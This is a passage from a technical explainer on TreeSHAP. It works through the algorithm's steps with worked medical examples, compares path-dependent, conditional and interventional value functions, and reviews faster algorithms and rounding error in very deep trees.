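| Add cough ($z = 0.8$, $o = 1$) | 0.133 | 0.217 | 0.333 |

The last row consists of 0.4/3, 1.3/6 and 1/3, the three terms in the headache example.

At every split, the algorithm goes down both branches, with a separate copy of the list for each. On the branch that the patient's value selects, $o$ stays the same, and on the other it becomes 0. The algorithm calls EXTEND once per node rather than once per leaf and feature, so leaves that share the upper part of their paths also share the work done there.

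### UNWIND

At a leaf, the list holds the weights that would apply to a further feature, but the path has no more features. The leaf formula for fever uses the list for all the other features on the path. UNWIND produces that list by undoing the call to EXTEND that added fever.

UNWIND solves the update equation backward, starting with the largest size. In the list 0.133, 0.217, 0.333, the last entry is the old last entry times 2/3, so the old last entry was 0.333 × 3/2 = 0.5. The middle entry is the sum of contributions from both old entries. The old last entry contributed 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.083. The remaining 0.133 is one third of the old first entry, which was therefore 0.4. The list without fever is 0.4 and 0.5, the same list EXTEND produces from cough alone.

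The algorithm adds up this list and gets 0.9, which is cough's average factor in the leaf formula. It multiplies the sum by $o - z = 0.5$ for fever and by the leaf's value of 80, then adds the result, 36, to fever's SHAP value. For cough, UNWIND returns 0.25 and 0.5, which sum to 0.75, so the algorithm adds 0.75 × 0.2 × 80 = 12 to cough's SHAP value. If the patient fails the condition on a feature, $o$ is 0 and the second source disappears, so UNWIND only divides each entry by $z$ and by the fraction that EXTEND applied.

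UNWIND can remove fever directly, even though fever was not the last feature to join the path. Each call to EXTEND multiplies the polynomial by a bracket, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so the list would have been the same if cough had come first. UNWIND can therefore divide by any of these brackets. Without UNWIND, we could rebuild the list for each feature from all the others, but this would take up to $D$ calls to EXTEND per feature instead of one call to UNWIND.

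### A feature that appears twice

Trees often split on a numerical feature more than once along a path. Suppose 40% of the patients with a fever have a systolic blood pressure above 125, and 75% of those are at or below 150. The path to a leaf with value 80 splits on blood pressure twice, but the two splits together set one condition, a value between 125 and 150. Mitchell and colleagues merge repeated splits into such ranges before the main computation.

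The original algorithm gets the same result as it goes down the tree. At the second split, it finds blood pressure already in the path, removes it with UNWIND, multiplies the old factors by the new ones, and adds the feature back with EXTEND. The factor for an unknown blood pressure becomes 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. The factor for a known one is 1 only if the patient passes both splits.

If the algorithm treated the two blood pressure splits as separate players, it would also average over cases in which blood pressure is known at one split but not at the other. For a patient who meets all the conditions, fever would get 25 from this leaf and the two blood pressure splits would together get 43, instead of the correct 26 and 42. Both pairs add up to 68, so checking the sum of the SHAP values would not reveal the mistake.

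### An error in the printed pseudocode

The EXTEND pseudocode in the accepted manuscript of the journal version divides by the wrong number. It sets $l$ to the length of the list before the new entry is added and then divides by $l$, but it should divide by the new length, $l + 1$. Mitchell and colleagues print the step correctly, as does a Python version written for readability in the SHAP library's documentation.

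A literal implementation of the manuscript's version gives 30 for fever and 4.8 for cough in the three-leaf tree. These add up to 34.8 instead of 48, so checking the sum reveals the mistake. Checking the sum would not reveal it in Model A, where all the unknown factors are 0.5 and the faulty divisor gives the correct 30 and 30, so a tree with uneven covers is a better test.

The error doesn't seem to have affected any results. Lundberg and colleagues compared their actual code with the slow method on thousands of random models and data sets with fewer than 15 features, and this comparison would have revealed the error.

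### The running time

EXTEND and UNWIND each go through the list once, and the list has at most $D + 1$ entries, so each call takes $O(D)$ time. At an internal node, the algorithm calls EXTEND once and UNWIND at most once, which takes $O(D)$ time. At a leaf, it calls UNWIND once for every feature on the path, up to $D$ times, which takes $O(D^2)$ time. There are about as many leaves as internal nodes, so the work at the leaves determines the overall bound. Explaining one row takes $O(LD^2)$ time for a tree and $O(TLD^2)$ for the ensemble.

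The running time no longer depends on the number of features. The memory requirement, $O(D^2 + M)$, still does, because the output has one number per feature. The $D^2$ term comes from storing a copy of the list for each level of the tree.

For the mortality model, $TLD^2$ is about 1.7 million, compared with $6.5 \times 10^{28}$ for the slow method. In Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 test, TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction of an XGBoost model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10.

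The bound is linear in the number of leaves, but the number of leaves can double with each additional level, so depth is still expensive. Yang trained random forests of 100 trees on census data and timed the original algorithm on 10,000 rows, using a single processor core:

| Maximum depth | Leaves in the forest | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,549 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 14,004 | 61 |
| 12 | 57,913 | 480 |
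| 16 | 140,653 | 1,806 |

From the first forest to the last, the number of leaves grows 91-fold and the running time about 750-fold. Much of the difference must come from the longer paths. Since $D^2$ grows 16-fold, the running time could grow about 1,450-fold under the bound. The measured increase is smaller, probably because many leaves lie well above the maximum depth and long paths tend to repeat features. Later algorithms, such as the one by Yu and colleagues, reduce the running time per tree to $O(LD)$.

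### SHAP interaction values

The fever has a SHAP value of 36 for the patient who also has a cough and 16 for the patient who doesn't. A single number per feature can't show where this difference comes from. SHAP interaction values split each SHAP value into a main effect and one part for every other feature. For features $i$ and $j$, the interaction value is

$$\Phi_{i,j} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{S:\; i,j \notin S} \frac{(M-2-|S|)!\;|S|!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr].$$

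The bracket is the amount by which knowing $j$ changes the marginal contribution of $i$. The factor 1/2 splits the interaction equally between the two features, so $\Phi_{i,j} = \Phi_{j,i}$. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus the sum of its interaction values.

For the patient with both symptoms, the only possible $S$ is the empty set and the bracket is 80 − 64 − 40 + 32 = 8, which is split equally to give fever and cough 4 each. The main effects are 36 − 4 = 32 for fever and 12 − 4 = 8 for cough, and the four numbers again add up to 48. For the patient with a fever and no cough, the bracket is 0 − 64 − 0 + 32 = −32, so the interaction value is −16. Fever's main effect is 16 + 16 = 32, the same as before, so the two patients' SHAP values for fever differ only because of the interaction.

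In real models, this shows up as spread in a plot of a feature's SHAP values. In the mortality model, people with the same systolic blood pressure can have quite different SHAP values for it, and subtracting the interaction with age removes much of the spread. Age also interacts with sex. Being male always raises the predicted risk, but Lundberg and colleagues found that the gap between men and women changes with age and is largest at about 60.

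TreeSHAP can compute the interaction values with small changes. For each feature $j$, it runs once with $j$ fixed as known and once with $j$ fixed as unknown, and $\Phi_{i,j}$ is half the difference between the two results for feature $i$. In the example, fever adds 40 when the cough is known and 32 when it isn't, and half the difference is 4. Two runs for each of the $M$ features take $O(TMLD^2)$ time, which again depends on the number of features. Mitchell and colleagues reduced this to $O(TLD^3)$ by considering, for each leaf, only the features on its path.

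## Two trees that compute the same function and rank the features in opposite orders

The three-leaf tree splits on fever first, but training could just as well have put cough at the root. Suppose that 100 of the 500 training patients without a fever have a cough. The data are then symmetric in the two symptoms: 400 patients have both, 400 have neither, 100 have only a fever and 100 have only a cough. A second tree splits on cough first. It sends the 500 patients without a cough to a leaf with value 0 and the other 500 to a fever split, where 400 reach a leaf with value 80 and 100 reach a leaf with value 0.

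Both trees output 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. For that patient, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives fever 36 and cough 12 in the original tree. In the twin, the symptoms are swapped, so fever gets 12 and cough gets 36. The global importance ranking also reverses. Over the 1,000 rows, the mean absolute SHAP values are 26 for fever and 16.4 for cough in the original tree, and 16.4 and 26 in the twin.

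### How a resample picks the tree

With these rows, the two possible root splits tie. Either one lowers the mean squared error by 1,024, from 1,536 to 512. If a share $p$ of the rows has the symptom at the root and a share $q$ has both symptoms, the reduction is

$$6{,}400\,q^2\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The share $q$ is the same for both candidates, so the root splits on the rarer symptom. That is fever if the resample has fewer patients with only a fever than patients with only a cough. In a bootstrap sample of 1,000 rows, the two counts are equal about 3% of the time, and otherwise each is equally likely to be smaller. About half of the retrained trees therefore have fever at the root, and half have cough. The flip rate is close to its maximum of 50%, even though all the trees make the same predictions.

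Model A had the same tie at its root, but only its Saabas values depended on which feature the tree split on first. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives 30 and 30 for either order of splits because fever and cough were independent in Model A. When the features are correlated, the TreeSHAP values can also depend on the order.

A random forest would hide much of this disagreement. One grown on these 1,000 rows contains both tree layouts in about equal numbers, so by linearity its SHAP values average out to about 24 for each symptom.

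### Four more points for fever

If the twin is changed to add 4 to the output for every patient with a fever, it outputs 84 for both symptoms, 4 for a fever alone and 0 otherwise, and its average prediction is 34. Path-dependent TreeSHAP returns 44 if only the fever is known and 67.2 if only the cough is known. Fever adds 10 if it comes first and 16.8 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 13.4.

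A fever now raises the output by 4 points more than in the original tree, whether or not the patient has a cough. Yet fever's SHAP value has dropped from 36 to 13.4. The consistency property in Lundberg and colleagues' 2019 paper says that a feature's attribution should not decrease if the model changes so that the feature's contribution "increases or stays the same regardless of the other inputs". Path-dependent TreeSHAP violates this property if "contribution" means the feature's effect on the function the model computes.

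The proof of the consistency property is correct, because it compares value functions. Fever contributes 32 and 40 in the original tree's value function but 10 and 16.8 in the changed twin's, so the property does not apply to that pair. Between the twin and the changed twin, fever's contributions rise from 8 and 16 to 10 and 16.8, and its SHAP value rises from 12 to 13.4, as the property requires. Sarpong and Commey state that TreeSHAP satisfies the consistency axiom, which is right only for value functions. Someone who compares two retrained models sees their outputs and would naturally expect consistency to hold for those as well.

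With exactly these proportions, training would put fever at the root and so would not grow the changed twin, because a fever split lowers the error by 1,156 and a cough split by 1,102. But the margin is small, and cough still gets to the root in roughly one in five bootstrap samples.

### Conditional and interventional value functions

The reversal comes from the value function. There are two standard alternatives that do not refer to the tree's layout. Let $f$ be the function the model computes, $x$ the case to explain and $X$ a random case from the population. The conditional value function averages the output over cases that match the known features:

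$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,].$$

The interventional value function keeps the known features at their values in $x$ and draws all the others from the population as a whole:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S, X_{-S})\,].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the values of the known features and $X_{-S}$ holds those of the unknown ones. Many papers call the first version observational and the second marginal.

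For the patient with both symptoms, the conditional output for a known fever is 64, because 80% of patients with a fever have a cough. By symmetry, it is also 64 for a known cough. The interventional version does not account for the fact that a fever makes a cough more likely. It uses the rate of coughs among all patients, which is half, so the output is 40 for either known symptom.

| Value function | Only fever known | Only cough known | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
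|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, fever at the root | 64 | 40 | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, cough at the root | 40 | 64 | 12 | 36 |
| Conditional | 64 | 64 | 24 | 24 |
| Interventional | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP mixes the other two, and the order of the splits determines the mixture. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (Zhou, Chen and Hu, 2022) traces the error to the assumption behind the cover weights that, at a split on an unknown feature, the known features carry no information about the branch beyond what the path above already implies. With fever at the root, a known fever leads to a node where 80% of the rows have a cough, so the weights there reflect the correlation. When only the cough is known, TreeSHAP reaches the fever split first and gives the fever branch a weight of 0.5, although 80% of the patients with a cough have a fever. The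 paper proposes fitting a small machine learning model at each split to predict the branch from the known features. In the example, this model would return 0.8 and correct the 40 to 64.

The conditional and interventional SHAP values agree here only because the two symptoms have symmetric roles. For a patient with a fever but no cough, the conditional values are 16 for fever and −48 for cough, while the interventional values are 4 and −36. Path-dependent TreeSHAP happens to give the conditional values for the original tree and the interventional values for the twin.

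The alternatives also differ in whether the consistency property holds for the function itself. In an interventional SHAP value, every marginal contribution is an average of differences in the output when one feature changes and all others stay fixed. If all these differences stay the same or grow, the SHAP value cannot fall, as long as the population is the same. For example, adding 4 points for a fever raises fever's interventional value from 24 to 26. Conditional values have no such guarantee. If we instead subtract 10 points from the original function for every patient with a cough, the effect of a fever doesn't change. Fever's interventional value stays at 24, but its conditional value drops from 24 to 22.5, because a patient with a fever is more likely to have a cough, which now lowers the output by 10 points.

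### One background row at a time

In practice, the interventional average runs over a set of background rows. By linearity, the algorithm can explain the patient against each row separately and average the results. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) calls each comparison a single-reference game. Its values add up to the patient's prediction minus the background row's prediction, so they explain why the model gives this patient a higher risk than the other.

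With a single background row, every feature has a definite value. A known feature takes the patient's value and an unknown one takes the value in the background row. Each set of known features therefore leads to exactly one leaf, and no branch needs a weight. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives a full proof of how the algorithm uses this. At each split on the path to a leaf, there are four possibilities:

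- Only the patient's value leads toward the leaf. The feature must then be known.
- Only the background row's value leads toward the leaf. The feature must then be unknown.
- Both values do, and it makes no difference whether the feature is known.
- Neither does. No set of known features reaches the leaf, which contributes nothing.

A leaf also contributes nothing if one split requires a feature to be known and another split requires the same feature to be unknown.

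For any other leaf, let $a$ be the number of features that must be known, $b$ the number that must be unknown, and $c$ the leaf's value. Among the sets of these $a+b$ features, exactly one reaches the leaf, the set of all $a$ features without any of the $b$. In a random order of arrival, the leaf's output therefore switches on when the last of the $a$ features arrives, provided none of the $b$ has come before. It switches off again when the first of the $b$ arrives. The contributions to the SHAP values are

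$$+\,c\,\frac{(a-1)!\;b!}{(a+b)!} \quad\text{and}\quad -\,c\,\frac{a!\;(b-1)!}{(a+b)!},$$

the first for each feature that must be known and the second for each feature that must be unknown. The fractions are the probabilities that the feature in question is the one that switches the leaf on or off. Path-dependent TreeSHAP had to keep a list of totals for all set sizes, but here two counts are enough.

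For the patient with both symptoms, only the leaf with value 80 matters. There are four kinds of background row:

| Background row | Share of rows | Must be known | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 0.4 | Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0.1 | Cough | 0 | 80 |
| Cough only | 0.1 | Fever | 80 | 0 |
| Neither symptom | 0.4 | Both features | 40 | 40 |

Fever's average is 0.1 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 24, and cough's is the same. The twin tree tests the same two conditions on the way to this leaf, but in the opposite order. The counts don't depend on the order, so the table is identical for both trees.

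Negative contributions appear when the patient lacks a symptom. For example, if the patient has only a fever and the background row has only a cough, the model outputs 0 for both. A hybrid of the two reaches the leaf with value 80 only when its fever value comes from the patient and its cough value comes from the background row, so fever gets 40 and cough gets −40.

The algorithm doesn't have to visit every leaf. Where the patient and the background row take the same branch, it follows only that branch. Where they differ but the path has already settled whether the feature is known, the algorithm follows the corresponding value. It goes down both branches only at the remaining splits. In the version by Lundberg and colleagues, each leaf passes one positive and one negative contribution up to its parent, so each node needs only constant work. For $R$ background rows, the total is $O(TRL)$.

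For shallow trees, this takes more computation than the path-dependent version, whose bound is $O(TLD^2)$. Lundberg's team used 200 background rows. For the mortality model, whose trees have depth 4, that means about 21.6 million steps per patient instead of 1.7 million. Using fewer rows saves time but adds sampling error. If an analyst draws the background rows at random, fever's value of 24 has a standard error of about 2.7 with 100 rows and 0.8 with 1,000. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, by Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), gives a method that avoids this trade-off for moderately deep trees. The method processes the background rows once and stores the results in the tree, so the running time grows with the number of explained rows plus the number of background rows, rather than with their product.

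### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance requires that two models with the same output for every input get the same attributions. The conditional and interventional value functions both satisfy it because they depend only on the function the model computes and the distribution of the data. The twin trees show that path-dependent TreeSHAP violates implementation invariance.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) established this with a less symmetric pair of trees. The two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, range from −1 to 1. The function is 2.03 wherever $X_2$ is negative. Where $X_2$ is positive, it is 1 for negative $X_1$ and 2 for positive $X_1$. One tree splits on $X_2$ first and needs three leaves, while the other splits on $X_1$ first and needs four. The researchers chose the data distribution so that the two root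 splits are almost equally good, leaving a variance of 0.160 for $X_2$ and 0.158 for $X_1$. A slightly different sample could therefore produce either tree.

In the region where the function is 1, which holds 27% of the data, their parameters give these SHAP values:

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $X_2$ at the root | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, $X_1$ at the root | −0.287 | −0.453 |
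| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

So in more than a quarter of all cases, the layout of the tree determines which feature looks more important. The same paper shows that two relatives of TreeSHAP also fail implementation invariance: the Saabas method and an "eject" variant, which stops evaluating a tree at the first split on an unknown feature.

Filom's group also proved a theorem that explains why covers cannot fix the problem in general. If every split of a tree is extended across the whole input space, the splits form a grid. Both the interventional and the path-dependent SHAP values are constant within each cell of this grid, but the interventional values are weighted sums of the cells' probabilities, whereas the path-dependent values use ratios of the leaves' probabilities. A leaf can cover several cells. The no-fever leaf of the original tree covers two, one for patients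 with a cough and one for patients without. The tree does not record how the leaf's 500 rows divide between them, so any method that uses only the tree has to rely on a guess. More training data would not help, and Liu's team proves that the gap can persist however large the sample.

The boosting library CatBoost is an exception, because it grows symmetric trees, which use the same feature and threshold at every node of a level. Each cell that can contain data is then a separate leaf, so the covers contain all the necessary probabilities. Path-dependent TreeSHAP can still be wrong on a symmetric tree. If the original tree also split its no-fever rows on cough, with a value of 0 in both new leaves, TreeSHAP would still give fever 36 and cough 12. Filom and his coauthors derived a formula that computes the interventional values from the covers of symmetric trees, in effect using the whole training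 set as background data. Their program stores the values for every leaf in a table. In the journal version, they report that building the tables for a model with 1,000 trees took 51 seconds without parallel processing, after which explaining 100 rows took 0.07 seconds.

### The case for each value function

Implementation invariance rules out the path-dependent version but not the interventional or conditional one. Supporters of interventional values point out that these values reflect how the function uses its features, so an unused feature always gets 0. Merrick and Taly illustrate conditional values with a moving company that hires every man and no women. In their data, 90% of the applicants are men, half of all applicants are good lifters, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional values are 0.05 for his sex and 0.05 for his lifting, because anyone who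 lifts well must be a man. The interventional values are 0.10 and 0. An auditor who saw only the conditional values would conclude that the company cares about lifting as much as about sex.

Interventional values still depend on the data as well as the function. If the company hires only men who lift well, the two requirements count equally in the rule, but the interventional values for the same applicant are 0.05 for his sex and 0.45 for his lifting, because most background rows describe men.

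The main objection to interventional values is that they mix features from different people. A hybrid row might combine a toddler's age with an adult's weight. The tree returns a number for that row, but training did nothing to make the number sensible. This also matters when the model is retrained. Suppose fever and cough always occurred together. One training run might then produce a tree that splits only on fever, and another a tree that splits only on cough. The two trees would disagree only on patients with one symptom but not the other, and no such patients exist. For someone with both symptoms, the interventional values are 40 for fever and 0 for cough in the first tree and the reverse in the second. The conditional values are 20 and 20 in both. So interventional values stay the same when a tree's layout changes but its function doesn't, while conditional values also stay the same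 when the function changes in ways that don't affect real cases.

This protection is hard to obtain. Conditional values require the expected output for every set of known features. Few training rows match any long list of known values, so the analyst has to model how the features depend on one another. Errors in that model cause errors in the explanation. As late as September 2026, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* found no existing method that combined a conditional value function with valid large-sample confidence intervals for global importance, and set out to develop one.

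Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the question, and support this with two experiments on linear models. In the first, they trained a model of loan defaults on data from LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value and set them to their averages one by one in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is nearly true by definition, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is exactly the amount by which the output changes when the feature moves to its average. It does confirm that relying on conditional values can lead an applicant to focus on features that the model hardly uses.

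The second experiment used gene activity measured in leukemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional values could credit a causal gene that the Lasso had dropped in favor of a correlated one. The interventional ranking also improved when the researchers replaced the Lasso with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so changing the model can help in the same way as changing the value function.

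Their distinction seems right to me in substance, and it gives little reason to use the path-dependent version, which describes neither the function nor the data faithfully when features are correlated.

 Its practical advantage is that it needs no background data.

### What the software computes by default

The default has changed more than once. In 2019, Lundberg's TreeExplainer used the path-dependent version by default. By 2023, according to Filom's paper, the default was interventional. According to the SHAP library's current documentation, the default became "auto" in version 0.47. This setting computes interventional values if the user supplies background data and path-dependent values if not. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows.

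An analyst who passes only the model to the library therefore gets path-dependent values. For the patient with both symptoms, these are 36 and 12 from one tree and 12 and 36 from the other. A colleague who also passes the 1,000 training rows as background data, and makes sure the library uses all of them, gets 24 and 24 from either tree. Liu and colleagues note that XGBoost and LightGBM also use the path-dependent version. It is the default for trees in shapiq, a newer Python library for Shapley values and interactions. Anyone who compares SHAP values across retrained models should record which version produced them.

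## Very deep trees: faster algorithms and rounding error

TreeSHAP's formulas give exact Shapley values in real arithmetic, but computers round after every operation, keeping only about 16 significant digits in double precision or 7 in single precision. This rounding makes no practical difference for shallow trees, but for some random forests with paths of 100 splits, the SHAP library returns values whose sum misses the required total by about a billion.

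Deep trees are also slow to explain, because the original algorithm's running time grows with the square of the depth. Researchers worked on speed first. One of the faster algorithms made the rounding errors far worse, but its successors nearly eliminated them.

### Caching and graphics processors

Fast TreeSHAP v2, by Yang, saves time when there are many rows to explain. A leaf's contribution for a given row depends only on which conditions along the leaf's path the row meets, and a path with $D$ features allows at most $2^D$ combinations. The algorithm computes the result for each combination in advance and stores it in a table, which cuts the time per row and tree from $O(LD^2)$ to $O(LD)$. The table takes $O(L2^D)$ memory, so a depth of about 16 is the practical limit on an ordinary laptop. At that depth, building the table saves time overall only when there are more than about 8,000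 rows.

GPUTreeShap keeps the original arithmetic but runs it in parallel on a graphics processor. Mitchell and colleagues split the trees into paths from root to leaf and pack paths of different lengths together, so that the processor's units get about the same amount of work. One NVIDIA V100 computed SHAP values up to 19 times as fast as two 20-core CPUs, and interaction values up to 340 times as fast.

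### Polynomial arithmetic

Linear TreeShap also takes $O(LD)$ time per row and tree, but without an exponentially large table. Because leaves below the same split share the features above it, Yu and colleagues add up the leaves' polynomials on the way back to the root and extract the SHAP values once per branch, instead of once for every feature at every leaf. To add polynomials of different degrees, they first multiply the lower-degree one by $1 + y$ until the degrees match. This leaves the Shapley values unchanged because $1 + y$ is the bracket of a feature that has no effect.

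The algorithm stores each polynomial as its values at $D + 1$ fixed points, because multiplying or dividing then takes only one operation per point. But the Shapley weights apply to the coefficients, so the algorithm has to convert the values back. Yu and colleagues tested it on trees of depth 2 to 18 and found it faster than the original algorithm and both versions of Fast TreeSHAP. In deeper trees, the conversion causes serious errors.

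### The Shapley value as an integral

Three papers from 2026 avoid the coefficients by writing the Shapley value as an integral. Suppose that each feature becomes known at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature is already known with probability $t$. On a path with $k$ features, the probability that exactly the features in a set of size $s$ are known is $t^s(1-t)^{k-s-1}$. Averaging over the arrival time of $i$ gives the Shapley weight of that set:

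$$\int_0^1 t^s (1-t)^{k-s-1}\,dt = \frac{s!\,(k-s-1)!}{k!}.$$

At time $t$, another feature $j$ contributes the factor $o_j$ if it is known and $z_j$ if it is not, which makes $(1-t)z_j + t\,o_j$ on average. Since the features arrive independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages. A leaf with value $a$ and path features $P$ therefore contributes

$$\phi_i^{\text{leaf}} = a\,(o_i - z_i) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \in P \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[(1-t)\,z_j + t\,o_j\bigr]\,dt .$$

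One integral has replaced the sum over $2^{k-1}$ sets. It is a special case of a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972.

Take the leaf with value 80 in the three-leaf tree and a patient with both symptoms. As before, the factors are 0.5 for an unknown fever, 0.8 for an unknown cough and 1 for a known symptom. The integrals give the same SHAP values as the sum over sets:

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = 80 \times 0.5 \int_0^1 (0.8 + 0.2t)\,dt = 40 \times 0.9 = 36,$$

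$$\phi_{\text{cough}} = 80 \times 0.2 \int_0^1 (0.5 + 0.5t)\,dt = 16 \times 0.75 = 12.$$

Both integrands are straight lines, so their average is their value at the midpoint, $t = 1/2$. A single point gives the exact answer.

A third feature on the path makes the integrand quadratic. To explain headache, the algorithm integrates $(0.8 + 0.2t)(0.5 + 0.5t)$, and the exact result is 0.6833. The midpoint gives 0.675, slightly too low, but the average of the values at $t = 0.2113$ and $t = 0.7887$ is again exact. These points come from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which chooses $n$ points and weights so that the weighted sum is exact for every polynomial up to degree $2n - 1$. With $k$ features on the path, the integrand has degree at most $k - 1$, so $k/2$ points, rounded up, are enough.

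### Gradients and fixed points

*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) derives this computation from gradients. The method treats each feature as known with some probability, and a feature's gradient is how fast the expected output changes as that feature's probability rises. The feature's Shapley value is the average of this gradient as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. One pass through a tree computes the gradients for all features at one shared probability in $O(L)$ time. About $D/2$ such probabilities are enough, so the total is $O(LD)$, the same as for Linear TreeShap.

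*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses eight points for every tree, whatever its depth. In real arithmetic, this is exact for paths with up to 16 different features. One test model had paths with up to 48 features, which would need 24 points for an exact result. Eight points brought the error down to the limit of single precision, about $10^{-7}$, and more points made no visible difference. With a fixed number of points, the time per tree is $O(L)$. The paper tests eight points in experiments but does not prove that they are always enough. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound that a program can compute from the factors in advance, and uses it to choose the number of points for a given tolerance. Its tree benchmarks used enough points for an exact result.

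Wettenstein and colleagues timed their method on 12 XGBoost models, explaining 1,000 rows each. On a CPU, it was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as the original algorithm, with a median of 3.8. Models with a depth limit of 6 gained little. The largest gain was for a model of depth 52, where the time fell from 8.3 to 0.8 seconds. XGBoost has since adopted the new code, and the SHAP library calls that code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models, so users get the new algorithm by upgrading XGBoost, without changing their own programs.

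### Where the rounding errors come from

In the original algorithm, the trouble lies in UNWIND, which removes a feature from the path one set size at a time, starting with the largest. If the row meets the removed feature's condition, each step subtracts a multiple of the entry before. A rounding error in one entry therefore passes into the next. If $k$ features remain on the path, the update formula implies that an error in the entry for size $m$ arrives at the entry for size 0 multiplied by

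$$\pm\binom{k}{m} z^m,$$

where $z$ is the removed feature's factor when unknown. The largest binomial coefficient is 252 for 10 remaining features, about 155 million for 30, and about $5 \times 10^{28}$ for 99. Sixteen digits are ample for the first, but they cannot absorb the last unless $z$ is small. At a split on a rare word, nearly all training texts take the same branch, so $z$ is close to 1 on that branch and does little to dampen the error.

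Linear TreeShap has a similar weakness in its conversion from point values to coefficients. A step's condition number is the largest factor by which it can magnify a relative error. Li and colleagues found condition numbers above 100,000 at depth 20, and they grow exponentially with depth. They also tried points in the complex plane, which bring the condition number down to 1. But for deep trees, some intermediate results were too small for the computer to represent, and the error rose from $10^{-8}$ with 35 points to about 10 with 65.

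The integral needs neither step. Every factor $(1-t)z_j + t\,o_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and the quadrature weights are positive, so the computation for a leaf has no huge terms that must cancel. A very long product can still become too small to represent, so QuadraSHAP's general method adds the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying the factors.

### Forests of depth 100

Mohammadi and colleagues trained random forest classifiers on five collections of texts, using the frequencies of 5,000 words and phrases as features. Four of the forests reached a depth of 100. These trees are lopsided, with an average of only 242 leaves for the emotion data. The table gives the time in milliseconds to explain one text on a CPU in double precision, excluding training and setup.

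| Texts | Trees | Depth | Leaves in the forest | SHAP library | Linear TreeShap | QuadraSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 100 | 100 | 24,200 | 341 | 43.2 | 11.3 |
| IMDb film reviews | 100 | 20 | 51,099 | 27.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| SMS spam | 100 | 100 | 29,662 | 176 | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 300 | 100 | 180,676 | 1,707 | 87.4 | 60.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 300 | 100 | 83,125 | 773 | 43.3 | 27.3 |

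QuadraSHAP was 7 to 30 times as fast as the SHAP library and 1.1 to 3.8 times as fast as Linear TreeShap. The IMDb forest has twice as many leaves as the emotion forest but shorter paths, so the SHAP library explained it 12 times as fast.

To measure the error, Mohammadi and colleagues added the SHAP values to the average prediction and recorded the largest difference from the actual prediction. The forests output probabilities, so the SHAP values for a text should add up to a number between −1 and 1. At depth 100, the SHAP library and Fast TreeSHAP were off by about $10^9$, shapiq by about $10^{30}$, and Linear TreeShap by $10^{186}$ to $10^{271}$. QuadraSHAP's error was at most $10^{-13}$.

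QuadraSHAP's individual values also agreed with those from the program by Li and colleagues to within $10^{-14}$ in a separate test on trees up to 24 splits deep.

The CPU benchmark left out Quadrature-TreeSHAP because on a CPU it does essentially the same computation as QuadraSHAP. On a graphics processor, QuadraSHAP was faster than Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 tests, by a factor of 5.5 on average. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the difference to their implementations rather than the mathematics. For example, XGBoost rebuilds its representation of the trees and sends it to the graphics processor on every call, while QuadraSHAP keeps it there.

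### When the errors matter

Wettenstein and colleagues raised the depth limit of boosted trees trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and found the original algorithm unstable beyond depth 32. Boosted trees with a limit of 6 or 16 are well below that, as is the mortality model at depth 4. The risk is greater in random forests grown without a tight depth limit and in boosted trees that limit only the number of leaves. The XGBoost models in the benchmark, capped at 512 leaves, reached depths of 20 to 52.

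Linear TreeShap can fail much sooner. On simulated data with ten features, Mohammadi and colleagues measured its error as $6 \times 10^{-14}$ for forests with 10 leaves and about 10 for forests with 10,000 leaves.

The original algorithm's list grows only with the number of different features on the path, so depth alone does not cause the problem. A California housing model in the benchmark had trees of depth 20 but only eight features, so the binomial coefficients stayed below 100.

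When comparing retrained models, rounding errors in deep trees could be mistaken for instability. Checking the sum of the Shapley values for each model should catch errors as large as those at depth 100. Upgrading XGBoost is unlikely to affect the comparison for trees of moderate depth. In the graphics processor tests, XGBoost's new code differed from QuadraSHAP by at most about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which could reorder only features with nearly equal values.

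### Why other models are harder to explain

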